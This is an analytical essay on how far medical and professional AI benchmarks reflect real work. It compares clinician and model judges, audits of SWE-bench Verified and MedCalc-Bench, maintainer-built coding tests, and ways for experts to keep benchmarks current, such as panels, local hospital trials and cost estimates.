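Feng and colleagues tested this by giving the same pairs of answers, again without the systems' names, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Ranking four systems on five criteria puts 30 pairs of systems in order, six for each criterion. The published rank correlations imply that Gemini ordered 22 of these pairs the same way as the doctors, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12. As a jury, the three models matched the doctors on 14 pairs, close to the 15 expected by chance.

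GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the doctors ranked them last on every criterion. One judge this biased can skew the results of a jury of three, and this jury did worse than two of its members did alone.

According to the paper, the judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system. They can't have agreed on every criterion, since ranking OpenEvidence first each time would alone have produced 15 matches. Some mismatches mean little, however, because the doctors' scores were nearly tied. On accuracy, for example, Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart.

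The choice of judge can also change the scores. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers in the 2025 preprint, OpenEvidence scored 74.3 and UpToDate 75.2. With the three-model panel, they scored 62.6 and 61.3. The researchers seem to have reused the old answers, since the *Peer Review File* mentions new answers only for the clinicians' questions. If so, the same answers lost 12 to 14 points and the two tools swapped places, though other changes in scoring may have contributed.

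A leaderboard operator can use language models for most of the marking if clinicians first mark a good sample of the same kind of task and the models reproduce the clinicians' ranking. Checking the models on patient questions isn't enough if they will also mark letters, as MedHELM's different results for notes and replies suggest. No model should mark answers from its own developer's models.

### Who has an interest in the result?

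OpenEvidence called for Nature Medicine to retract the NYU study, alleging a massive undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says the study appeared after it refused the researchers' request for a software connection to power their hospital's own medical AI. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU team, told Spichak that the researchers stand by their work and disclosed their interests as the rules required.

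The 2025 preprint does disclose that Oermann had consulted for Google, whose Gemini model later came first in two of the three tests. It also lists his shares in three other companies. None of this shows that a rating was wrong. If OpenEvidence's account is true, the researchers had a possible motive, but the 12 clinicians didn't know whose answers they were scoring.

OpenEvidence had a larger role in the study it won. It helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and one of them analysed the data without knowing which system was which, following a plan written in advance.

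Recruitment is a weaker part of the evaluation. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 (1.2%) completed it. The rate was 1.6% among its users and 1.0% among other doctors. Doctors who answer an AI company's email may like AI tools more than their colleagues do, though it is less clear why they would prefer OpenEvidence's answers when they can't see which company's tool wrote them.

Doximity, which has its own AI tool for doctors, DoxGPT, has also published a comparison, *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026). It reports that in 1,315 side-by-side evaluations, doctors who had a preference favoured DoxGPT. In 67% of cases, they rated the preferred answer nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. Even if every doctor judged honestly, companies can leave out the comparisons they lose, as they can with benchmark results in launch announcements.

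### Which remedies work?

Hiding the systems' names stops doctors from rewarding a reputation, but they may still recognise a familiar style. In Real-POCQi, OpenEvidence's lead was 11 points larger among its own users, even though the names were hidden. These users may have recognised its answers, or they may use the tool because they like answers of that kind. Neither study compared ratings with and without names, so their results don't show how much blinding helped.

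Using several raters has a more predictable effect. If two clinicians correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k clinicians is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.27, as in MedHELM's check, averaging the ratings of two clinicians raises it to 0.43, five to 0.65 and eleven to 0.80. Having eleven doctors read every letter would be unreasonable. To rank models, it's better to spread the doctors over many letters, as the NYU study did.

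Averaging doctors' ratings removes only the errors that differ from one doctor to the next. If doctors in general prefer long answers, averaging the ratings of a hundred of them won't remove that preference. Using raters from several institutions helps when the preference is local. Feng and colleagues, who recruited across 36 states, say the 12 NYU raters came from a single institution.

In adjudication, a further expert decides when two raters disagree. This should work well for facts. If two doctors disagree about whether a dose is wrong, a third can check the patient's record. For tone or completeness, the third doctor only adds another opinion. None of these studies tested whether adjudication improves ratings. The seven clinicians who set CSEDB's weights agreed after three rounds, but people can also give in because they are tired of arguing.

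Narrower questions may help experts agree. When the NYU researchers reduced the four-point scores to acceptable or unacceptable, two clinicians agreed on roughly 78% to 92% of answers, depending on the criterion. They agreed about 93% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. That is weak evidence that doctors notice the same dangers, because two doctors who each flagged 4% of answers at random would agree almost as often. To find out, researchers would need to plant known errors and count how many each doctor catches.

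Disclosure lets readers know when to be suspicious, but not how far to adjust a score. Publishing the questions, answers and ratings is more useful because critics can then repeat the judging with other doctors. The best evidence for outside scrutiny comes from the NYU study, which had no clinicians as judges until a reviewer complained. The clinician test added in response is now the strongest part of the study.

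The hospital can use most of this in its trial. Two doctors could check every medicine in a sample of letters against the patient's record, without knowing which model wrote them, and a third could settle disagreements. The hospital could then ask family doctors outside its staff which of the accurate letters they would rather receive.

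## Does the same problem arise in other professions?

The best-known coding benchmark has some of the same weaknesses as medical exams, even though software ought to be the easiest field to test fairly. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a doctor has to read a letter to judge it. Programmers also publish much of their work, including bug reports and fixes.

### Tests that reject correct code

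SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the project's code, then writes a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model hasn't seen. The project's programmers wrote those tests with their own fix in mind.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name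 would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention at all. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no model could solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required, so the benchmark was by then partly measuring memory.

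Experts had already screened these problems. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates before it kept 500. The later audit had more reviewers per problem, and they could focus on the problems that a strong model kept failing.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept and have to look after the code afterwards, may reject code that works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

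They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

With only 47 human fixes, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. Recalculating METR's averages with those two figures gives a gap of about 16 or 30 points, so a gap remains in either case.

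Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the fault. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality, a difference that a team choosing a model by its test score would have missed.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap is evidence about the benchmark, not about what current models can do.

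### A benchmark written by maintainers

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, built its FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build it, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote each task's request and grading criteria, and decided which criteria were essential. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, add weighted points.

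Software checks whatever it can, and a language model grades qualities such as style. Another language model adapts some tests to the function names chosen by the model being tested, which deals with the get_annotation problem. To test the task, each author also has to write a bad solution that might pass and a good one that might fail.

In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines without it. The output was the same as if it had used the function for every line, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if somebody later changed the function, only the first line of the warning would change. The maintainer had listed correct use of the function as an essential criterion.

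The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-Bench. Real users leave a lot unsaid, so a coding task that spells out every requirement is unrealistic in the same way as a medical exam question that supplies every relevant fact about a patient.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects, adds security and speed improvements, and has 43% more essential criteria. The new version changed part of the ranking.

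| Model | Place and score on version 1.1 | Place and score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st, with 54.6% | 1st, with 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2nd, with 53.3% | 2nd, with 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 3rd, with 50.0% | 6th, with 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 4th, with 47.6% | 3rd, with 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5th, with 47.5% | 4th, with 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 6th, with 47.0% | 5th, with 24.3% |
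| Kimi K3 | 7th, with 44.2% | 8th, with 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8th, with 43.9% | 7th, with 19.3% |

Four of the 28 pairs of models swapped places, all of them below the top two. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth, so the company can hardly have designed the new version to favor it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Gemini 4 Carbon, which may account for some of its lead.

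FrontierCode tests something closer to real work than SWE-bench Verified does, but it is hard to tell how well. In its own analysis, Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page marks the previous version "Not enough info". A convincing check would be to show a new set of graded changes to maintainers who didn't write the criteria and count how many they accept.

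### Office and professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations that people do mostly at a computer and that account for the most total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which.

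This is a clearer rule for choosing tasks than most leaderboards have, and it makes the omissions easy to find. It excludes manual work, and the health occupations include registered nurses and medical secretaries but not physicians. The model also gets one attempt at each task, with full instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of the work in an office is finding out what the client wants.

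Total pay has the same weakness as Vals AI's GDP weights, since it doesn't measure how much an occupation uses language models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject the principle altogether in *GDPx*. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12% on it at launch. GDPx may well be the better guide for an investor following the strongest models, but it doesn't measure how well models do an estate agent's work.

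Recent GDPval results are hard to find. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 74.9% of tasks. Several stronger models have appeared since. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, although its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls the model state of the art on professional work and cites other benchmarks.

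A good overall result can also hide a weakness in one profession. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile on Epoch AI's general scale. It scored 166 points overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

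### Lawyers who brought their own tasks

Law also has a licensing exam, and model developers have advertised their results on it. For *LegalBench* (2023), Guha, Nyarko and colleagues instead invited lawyers and legal scholars to contribute tasks, and collected 162. Some are small pieces of real legal work, such as deciding whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause. Others test a single skill that lawyers consider important, such as recognising hearsay.

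The lawyers also changed how the results are organised. Law students learn to spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion, and LegalBench sorts many of its tasks by these steps. A firm can therefore see whether a model knows a rule but applies it badly, which a single exam score would not show.

Even so, most LegalBench tasks have short answers that software can mark, and few involve long documents. The lawyers made the tasks more relevant but didn't remove the preference for easy marking. LegalBench leaves out drafting contracts and advising clients, just as the medical leaderboard leaves out discharge summaries. The collection also depends on what the contributors chose to offer, which came mostly from American law. As with MedHELM, engineers didn't choose a parallel set of tasks, so LegalBench can't show how much the lawyers' choices affected the ranking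 of models.

### Expert questions with wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, many of them scientific, written largely by academics and other specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research and estimated that the research contradicted 29% of the answers. The exam's makers later put the figure for these questions at about 18%.

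Part of the cause was that the makers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers could have caught such errors, but the makers didn't require them to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

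The same effect explains why OpenAI found so many flaws among the problems that o3 kept failing. Dropping the questions that every model solves, as Artificial Analysis did with its physics set, raises the share of faulty questions among those that remain. Experts who write questions can't prevent this alone, so experts also have to check the answers again after the filtering.

### Is medicine an extreme case?

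In all these fields, benchmarks have used tasks that are easy to collect and mark in place of the work itself. How badly this distorts a ranking seems to depend on how much of the real work benchmark builders can obtain and how much of it software can mark.

| Field | Material that builders can get | What software can mark |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Large open-source projects, but little private company code | Whether code works, but only partly whether it is easy to maintain |
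| Law | Court decisions and some contracts, but few client files | Short answers, but not advice or drafting |
| Office work | Few real files, so professionals write tasks specially | Figures and formats, but not whether a client would be satisfied |
| Medicine | Exams and journal cases, but few patient records | Exam answers and billing codes, but not letters |

Automatic marking is becoming more common where it is possible, which helps programmers most. Wang finds that 28.4% of benchmark papers in 2026 scored models by running their code or checking the results of their actions, up from 16.9% in early 2024.

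A biased choice of benchmarks does more harm when errors are serious, and an average score can hide those errors. Perrett and colleagues had an older model, ChatGPT Codex 5.2, write 20 scripts for a statistics competition that human experts had entered in 2016. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 data sets. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and three didn't run. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, which anyone would notice. Another had a typical error of about three standard deviations, which is far larger than most real effects but much easier to overlook. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would treat these failures alike. A wrong dose in a discharge summary is also easy to overlook, because it looks like any other number.

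Medical benchmarks are biased in much the same way as those in other professions, but the bias can probably do more harm in medicine than in almost any other field. Medicine combines confidential records, work that software can't mark, and mistakes that injure people. Law comes close, because client files are confidential and a bad argument can have serious consequences. It also has less than a third as many new benchmark papers as health care. This comparison is inexact because it uses only one or two benchmarks from each field.

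A software company is in a better position than the hospital. It can give several models a hundred bugs that its programmers fixed last year, run its own tests on the models' fixes, and ask the programmers which of the passing fixes they would accept. The hospital can also test models on old records, but no automated test can determine which letters are safe to send.

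## How can experts stay involved after a leaderboard is published?

Sayed and Schuldt call for experts to take part continuously. For the hospital's doctors, that would mean staying involved after they have built a good test of discharge summaries and ranked the models. Their case is strongest where a benchmark that was sound when published later becomes misleading.

### How a good test goes out of date

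A benchmark's answer key can become outdated when treatment guidelines change. If a new drug replaces an old one as the first choice, a model that recommends the new drug is marked wrong until the key is updated. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* makes this argument in general terms, and adds that treatment protocols differ between institutions and that patient populations change. The argument is sound, but documented cases of a new guideline overturning a benchmark's answer are hard to find, so it is unclear how much this distorts current rankings.

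Wrong answer keys are better documented. In MedCalc-Bench, one of the benchmarks in MedHELM, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value, such as a risk score. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the benchmark's calculators and fixed more than 20 errors, including seriously wrong formulas. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the benchmark with these errors.

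The audit also raised doubts about what the benchmark measures. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave two models the formula along with the question, their accuracy rose from about 52% to 81–85%. The original version therefore largely tests whether a model has memorised formulas. Doctors usually look formulas up, so a doctor on the team might have questioned this before publication.

Models also outgrow tests, as they have outgrown MedQA, and somebody then has to find harder tasks that still matter on a ward.

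New uses of LLMs also create gaps in what benchmarks test. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) discuss systems that work through a case step by step, deciding which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to start treatment. If a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain, an agent might order several unnecessary scans and still name the right disease. A benchmark that marks only the diagnosis would give it full marks. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would also score whether each step was appropriate, safe and worth its cost, which an exam question can't test.

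### MedCheck's survey of 56 benchmarks

Few builders of medical benchmarks plan for such changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering five phases of a benchmark, from design to governance. It applies the checklist to 56 medical benchmarks, and each benchmark earns 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion.

| Phase | Criteria | Average score |
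|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 74.5% |
| Building the data set | 11 | 74.7% |
| Software and scoring methods | 8 | 52.1% |
| Checking the benchmark's validity | 6 | 49.1% |
| Documentation and governance | 9 | 66.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text calls the software and scoring phase the least developed, at 52.4%, but the validity phase is weaker by these figures. Only one benchmark had even preliminary evidence that its scores match performance in real clinical use.

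Only 23% of the benchmarks clearly reported that medical experts had taken part, and 16% didn't mention experts at all. Of all the benchmarks, 55% had no clear procedure for expert review of the data, 80% had no clear maintenance plan, and 63% had no public channel through which a doctor could report a wrong answer.

These gaps are hard to see in the governance score of 66.2%, because most of its nine criteria concern other things, such as documentation, peer review and open access to code and data. Nearly every benchmark did well on open access, as expected, because Chen and colleagues had excluded those without public data or code.

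The researchers relied on published documents and gave no points for anything the documents left out. The 23% is therefore the share of builders who described their experts' work, and the share who consulted experts may be much higher. GPT-4o drafted the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience of clinical informatics checked and corrected them.

A high score for expert involvement can also mean little. The paper's worked example, whose description matches MedQA, gets full marks on this measure because two doctors checked that the accompanying textbooks contained enough information to answer the questions. The builders could earn those marks without asking either doctor whether exam questions were the right test.

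Chen and colleagues report that benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores agreed better with models' results on difficult cases from JAMA, but they compared only three benchmarks and three models. MedQA, which scored 0.55 on MedCheck, ranked the models in the same order as the JAMA cases did, while BRIDGE, which scored 0.83, had two of them tied. A buyer can use the MedCheck checklist to find out whether anyone maintains a benchmark, but not to predict whether its ranking is right.

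### Who decides, and who pays?

Experts could stay involved in several ways, which differ in who has control and who bears the cost.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing review panel | Appointed experts | Whoever runs the panel | Proposals |
| Private data run by the host, as in MedHELM | The host and its partners | Mainly the host | A working leaderboard |
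| Hospitals validate public benchmarks | Each hospital | Each hospital | A small experiment at one medical centre |
| Regenerated test | Models, within limits set by researchers | Whoever runs the test | One exam of 300 questions |
| Written statement of assumptions | Designers write it, buyers apply it | Designers, for the writing | One worked example |
| Buyer's own trial | The buyer's staff | The buyer | A small study at one medical centre |

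### A standing panel

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* proposes detailed rules for keeping evaluation criteria current. Members of the group that maintains the criteria would serve fixed terms and could, for example, need a supermajority to change them. They would review the criteria on a regular cycle, and sooner after a major model release, a safety incident or a change in regulation. Each version would have a number and a list of changes, so readers could tell which version a product had passed.

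A panel for medical benchmarks should add new treatment guidelines to that list of triggers. It could then check the affected questions within weeks instead of waiting for the next review.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would also use panels to define a range of acceptable practice. For the patient with abdominal pain, a surgeon and an emergency doctor might order tests in different sequences, and both could be right. The panel would decide which sequences are acceptable and which are dangerous, and revise those limits as practice changes. This would be expensive, since the researchers expect such benchmarks to need realistic simulations and sustained work by experts.

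### Data that stays with the host

MedHELM's host runs models on private hospital data, so outsiders never see the questions and developers have a harder time training on them. This setup also lets doctors who know the records correct an answer key, and lets the host draw new cases from the same wards.

However, outsiders can't check the private benchmarks. A leaderboard like this also depends on one institution staying interested, and HELM, whose software MedHELM uses, is already maintained by volunteers.

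### Hospitals as validators

Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital test on its own patients whether a public benchmark's scores predict performance. The hospital would send researchers only a validation score, so it wouldn't have to share its records. A leaderboard of benchmarks would collect these scores, and the people who run model leaderboards would prioritize the benchmarks that did best. A developer could look for benchmarks endorsed by hospitals similar to its customers.

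The researchers' comparison of MedQA with patient notes shows how one hospital might calculate such a score, but it also shows how unreliable the score could be. If a benchmark has no predictive value, its rank correlation with real performance will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(m − 1),

where m is the number of models. With seven models, as in that experiment, this is about 0.41, so a worthless benchmark would land above 0.4 or below −0.4 about a third of the time. With 30 models, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Recruiting more hospitals wouldn't solve the problem if they all tested the same seven models, because the same lucky or unlucky choice of models would affect every result.

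Alaa and colleagues imagine researchers competing to have their benchmarks validated by the most hospitals. This competition could favour the benchmarks that are easiest to validate. A hospital can compare a model's billing codes with its own records by computer, but it needs doctors to judge a model's letters, so fewer hospitals might validate letter-writing benchmarks. A better leaderboard would show how strongly each benchmark predicted performance on each kind of task.

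### Tests that models write and mark

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a medical exam that researchers can regenerate whenever they need fresh questions. Six models write multiple-choice questions, with topics in proportion to the number of US physicians in each specialty. The same six models then rate every question, and a question stays in the exam only if at least four models rate it logically valid and at least four rate its medical accuracy 3 or higher out of 5. This repeats until each model has contributed 50 questions, and then all six answer all 300.

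A search of more than 200,000 public items found no near-copies of the new questions, so regenerating questions seems to deal well with contamination. But it didn't produce a useful ranking. The models, all from 2025, scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and the differences could be due to chance. Prem and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a gap of three percentage points would take about 2,900 questions.

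The models differed much more as question writers. The judges accepted 94.8% of GPT-5.1's questions but only 46.0% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Skill at writing exam questions is of little use to a hospital that needs a model to write letters.

Stricter judging by models can also remove questions that reveal what the models don't know. Four of the six models were clearly more likely to give a question the top accuracy mark if they had answered it correctly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 33 percentage points. Keeping only the 79 questions to which all six judges had given top marks raised the models' average score from about 88% to 98%. Some of the other questions may really have been faulty, but a model that doesn't know the answer may also mistake a correct answer key for an error.

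Doctors could help most with the questions on which the judges disagree. In the study, five doctors answered 90 of the accepted questions and flagged any that looked wrong. No doctor systematically checked the questions the judges rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

Every new version is also still a multiple-choice exam, so the hospital would learn nothing about letters.

### Writing down the assumptions

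Raman and colleagues propose a less demanding option called BenchmarkCards. A benchmark's designers fill in a standard form about how they tested the models, including who wrote the cases, what background those people had, and whether the model got one message or a whole conversation. A buyer then marks which of these conditions hold where the model will be used.

A card for DischargeMe, the MedHELM benchmark closest to the hospital's task, could state that the model is given discharge notes and a radiology report. The hospital wants a model that works from the whole record, so a doctor reading the card would see at once that this condition doesn't hold at the hospital.

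The next step is to measure how much the difference matters. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting local data and testing the assumptions about the task first, because that needs only the model and realistic inputs. The hospital could give each model the same cases twice, once as prepared notes and once as full records, and compare the letters. It would test assumptions about people, such as whether doctors notice a wrong dose in a draft, only after the models did well enough on the task. Those tests would need a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

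The researchers' example is the 61-point gap between models working alone and members of the public using them, which they divided among three assumptions. It shows that the method can locate a problem, but not that buyers with cards choose better models. Designers can also list only the assumptions they have noticed, so a team that has never seen a hospital ward might not mention that someone had already tidied the notes.

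### A trial on the buyer's own cases

A local trial avoids most of these problems because its cases come from the place where the model will be used, and it can be small. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of clinical summaries in general inpatient medicine, clinicians chose three key facts for each case, and the evaluation checked whether the summaries got them right. The researchers conclude that even a small local benchmark can give "a powerful signal" for choosing and improving a model.

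For a discharge letter, a doctor might list a new dose of a blood thinner, a pending biopsy result and the date of the next appointment as details to check. Choosing these takes far less time than marking a whole letter, and the hospital can reuse the list for every new model.

Suppose one model gets 90% of the key facts right and another gets 95%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, the hospital needs about 430 facts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three facts per letter, that is about 145 patients. Facts from the same letter tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the number, but having both models write about the same patients lowers it. If a doctor needs two minutes per patient to choose the facts, the whole list takes about five hours.

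The method only checks for facts the doctor listed, so a letter could contain all three and an invented allergy and still get full marks. The method also doesn't measure whether the letter is clear or concise, so the hospital should still have doctors read a sample of letters in full. It could also replace a tenth of the test cases every month or so to cover new drugs and guidelines as they come into use.

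Other hospitals would learn little from the results unless they had similar patients and records. But a hospital could publish its method and its models' scores without releasing any letters, much as Alaa and colleagues suggest for validation.

### Is it too expensive?

Running the models is cheap by the standards of medical research. Bedi and colleagues estimated that one update of MedHELM, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, would cost at most $11,739, assuming May 2025 prices and that every model writes the longest answer allowed. About 62% of that is for the three language models that mark the free-text answers. Adding a single model would have cost between $805 and $1,806.

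The cost of doctors' time is harder to estimate because researchers seldom report hours, though some report the number of judgements. For *NPCBench* (2026), which tests models on care for a cancer of the upper throat, physicians labelled 1,017 criteria to check an automatic grader. These labels covered only 54 answers to six cases, or about 19 per answer.

| Work | Reported size or cost |
|---|---|
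| Run nine models on MedHELM | Up to $11,739 |
| Have one model answer MedEvalArena's 300 questions | $0.19 to $9.27 |
| Have doctors review MedHELM's task list | 29 doctors, about half an hour each |
| Have physicians check the grader in *NPCBench* | 1,017 labels |
| Detect a three-point gap between doctors and models on MedEvalArena | 4,500 answers from doctors |

Assuming two minutes per answer and $150 an hour for doctors, the last item would take 150 hours and cost $22,500, almost twice as much as the MedHELM update. The review of MedHELM's task list, which led to a much fuller list, would cost about $2,200 at the same hourly rate.

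Researchers can save doctors' time by having a language model look for problems first. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), a model audited all 1,047 test answers in MedCalc-Bench. Before the team began more demanding work, a physician checked seven of the cases flagged as likely errors to see whether the model's criticisms made medical sense.

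Doctors should also check a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the flagged ones can't reveal the errors that the model missed. If they find no mistakes in a sample of 60, the error rate among all the unflagged answers is probably below 5%.

The objection therefore holds for large studies in which doctors answer or mark thousands of questions, and probably for realistic simulations of whole hospital visits. It is a weak argument against asking doctors to review a task list, settle disputed answers or choose key facts.

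### Can experts keep up?

AI companies release models much more often than committees meet. Even MedEvalArena, designed for quick renewal, shows how long the human work can take. The researchers ran the models in October and November 2025, and the paper appeared on 20 November 2026. By then, developers had replaced all of its leading models.

The evidence supports this objection well for published studies, but less well for the work that experts need to do. The list of things a safe discharge letter must contain doesn't change when a company releases a new model. If doctors maintain that list and the answer key, staff can run each new model on the existing cases within days. Doctors would then have to hurry only when medicine changes, or when the automatic grader's scores stop matching their own.

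### Control by a few institutions

The evidence supports this objection too. Nearly all the doctors who reviewed MedHELM's task list worked at Stanford. Sayed and Schuldt observe that large organisations usually support leaderboards because evaluations need so much computing. Benchmarks are also mostly in English or Chinese. Of the 56 that Chen and colleagues examined, 45 used English and 17 used Chinese, while languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Hindi each appeared in only a few.

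Adding experts from the same institutions would concentrate control further. Local validation and local trials would spread it more widely, but small clinics may lack the staff and computers to take part. A panel with rotating members from different countries and kinds of hospital could represent them, though it would also have the disagreements and conflicts of interest that affect any group of experts.

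### What if the models know more than the doctors?

On the 90 MedEvalArena questions, the physicians scored 85.6% and the models 94.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and both figures are group scores. The models were counted as correct on a question if at least three of the six got it right. On 60 of the questions, two physicians answered and a third decided when they disagreed. On the other 30, each answered by only one physician, the physicians scored 73.3%.

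The physicians also flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who could use the AI tool OpenEvidence, upheld the original answer every time. This is a reason not to let one doctor overrule an answer key from memory. But it doesn't prove that the questions were good, since one person made the final decision with the AI tool's help.

Strong models can now help correct a benchmark's answer key. When Krohn-Grimberghe tested GPT-5.2 on MedCalc-Bench under the best conditions, it scored 95% to 97%, and most of the remaining "errors" came from wrong answers in the key or ambiguous questions. Cases where the best models' answers differ from the key are therefore a good place for doctors to start looking for mistakes.

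The objection partly holds for exam knowledge, and will hold more as models improve, but it applies much less to the hospital's letters. A doctor who would have missed a rare diagnosis can still check a dose against the patient's record. Doctors also know which omissions have caused trouble on their ward, which a model can't work out from medical knowledge alone.

### Could software build the benchmark instead?

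*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes how to build benchmarks from ordinary text without experts or other language models. The software finds the important terms in a field's research papers, selects sentences related to them, and cuts each sentence just before a specialist term. A sentence about reinforcement learning might stop at "the use of an Experience", and the model should predict "Replay". The score depends on how high the model ranks the correct word among all possible next words.

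The results correlated at 0.99 with a test that people compiled from a textbook on deep learning. Such a benchmark also costs little to renew when new papers appear. But the comparison covers only artificial intelligence, the field in which Sharma and colleagues developed the method. They also applied it to physics, biology and economics, but not to medicine.

The method measures whether a model knows a field's vocabulary and how its terms fit together. That could help a developer choose a model to train further on medical text. It can't replace expert judgement about usefulness, because completing a sentence is a different task from doing the work. Software could build such a test from the hospital's old letters in an afternoon. A model could score well on it by predicting the usual dose of a common drug, yet write a dangerous letter for a patient who needs an unusual dose.
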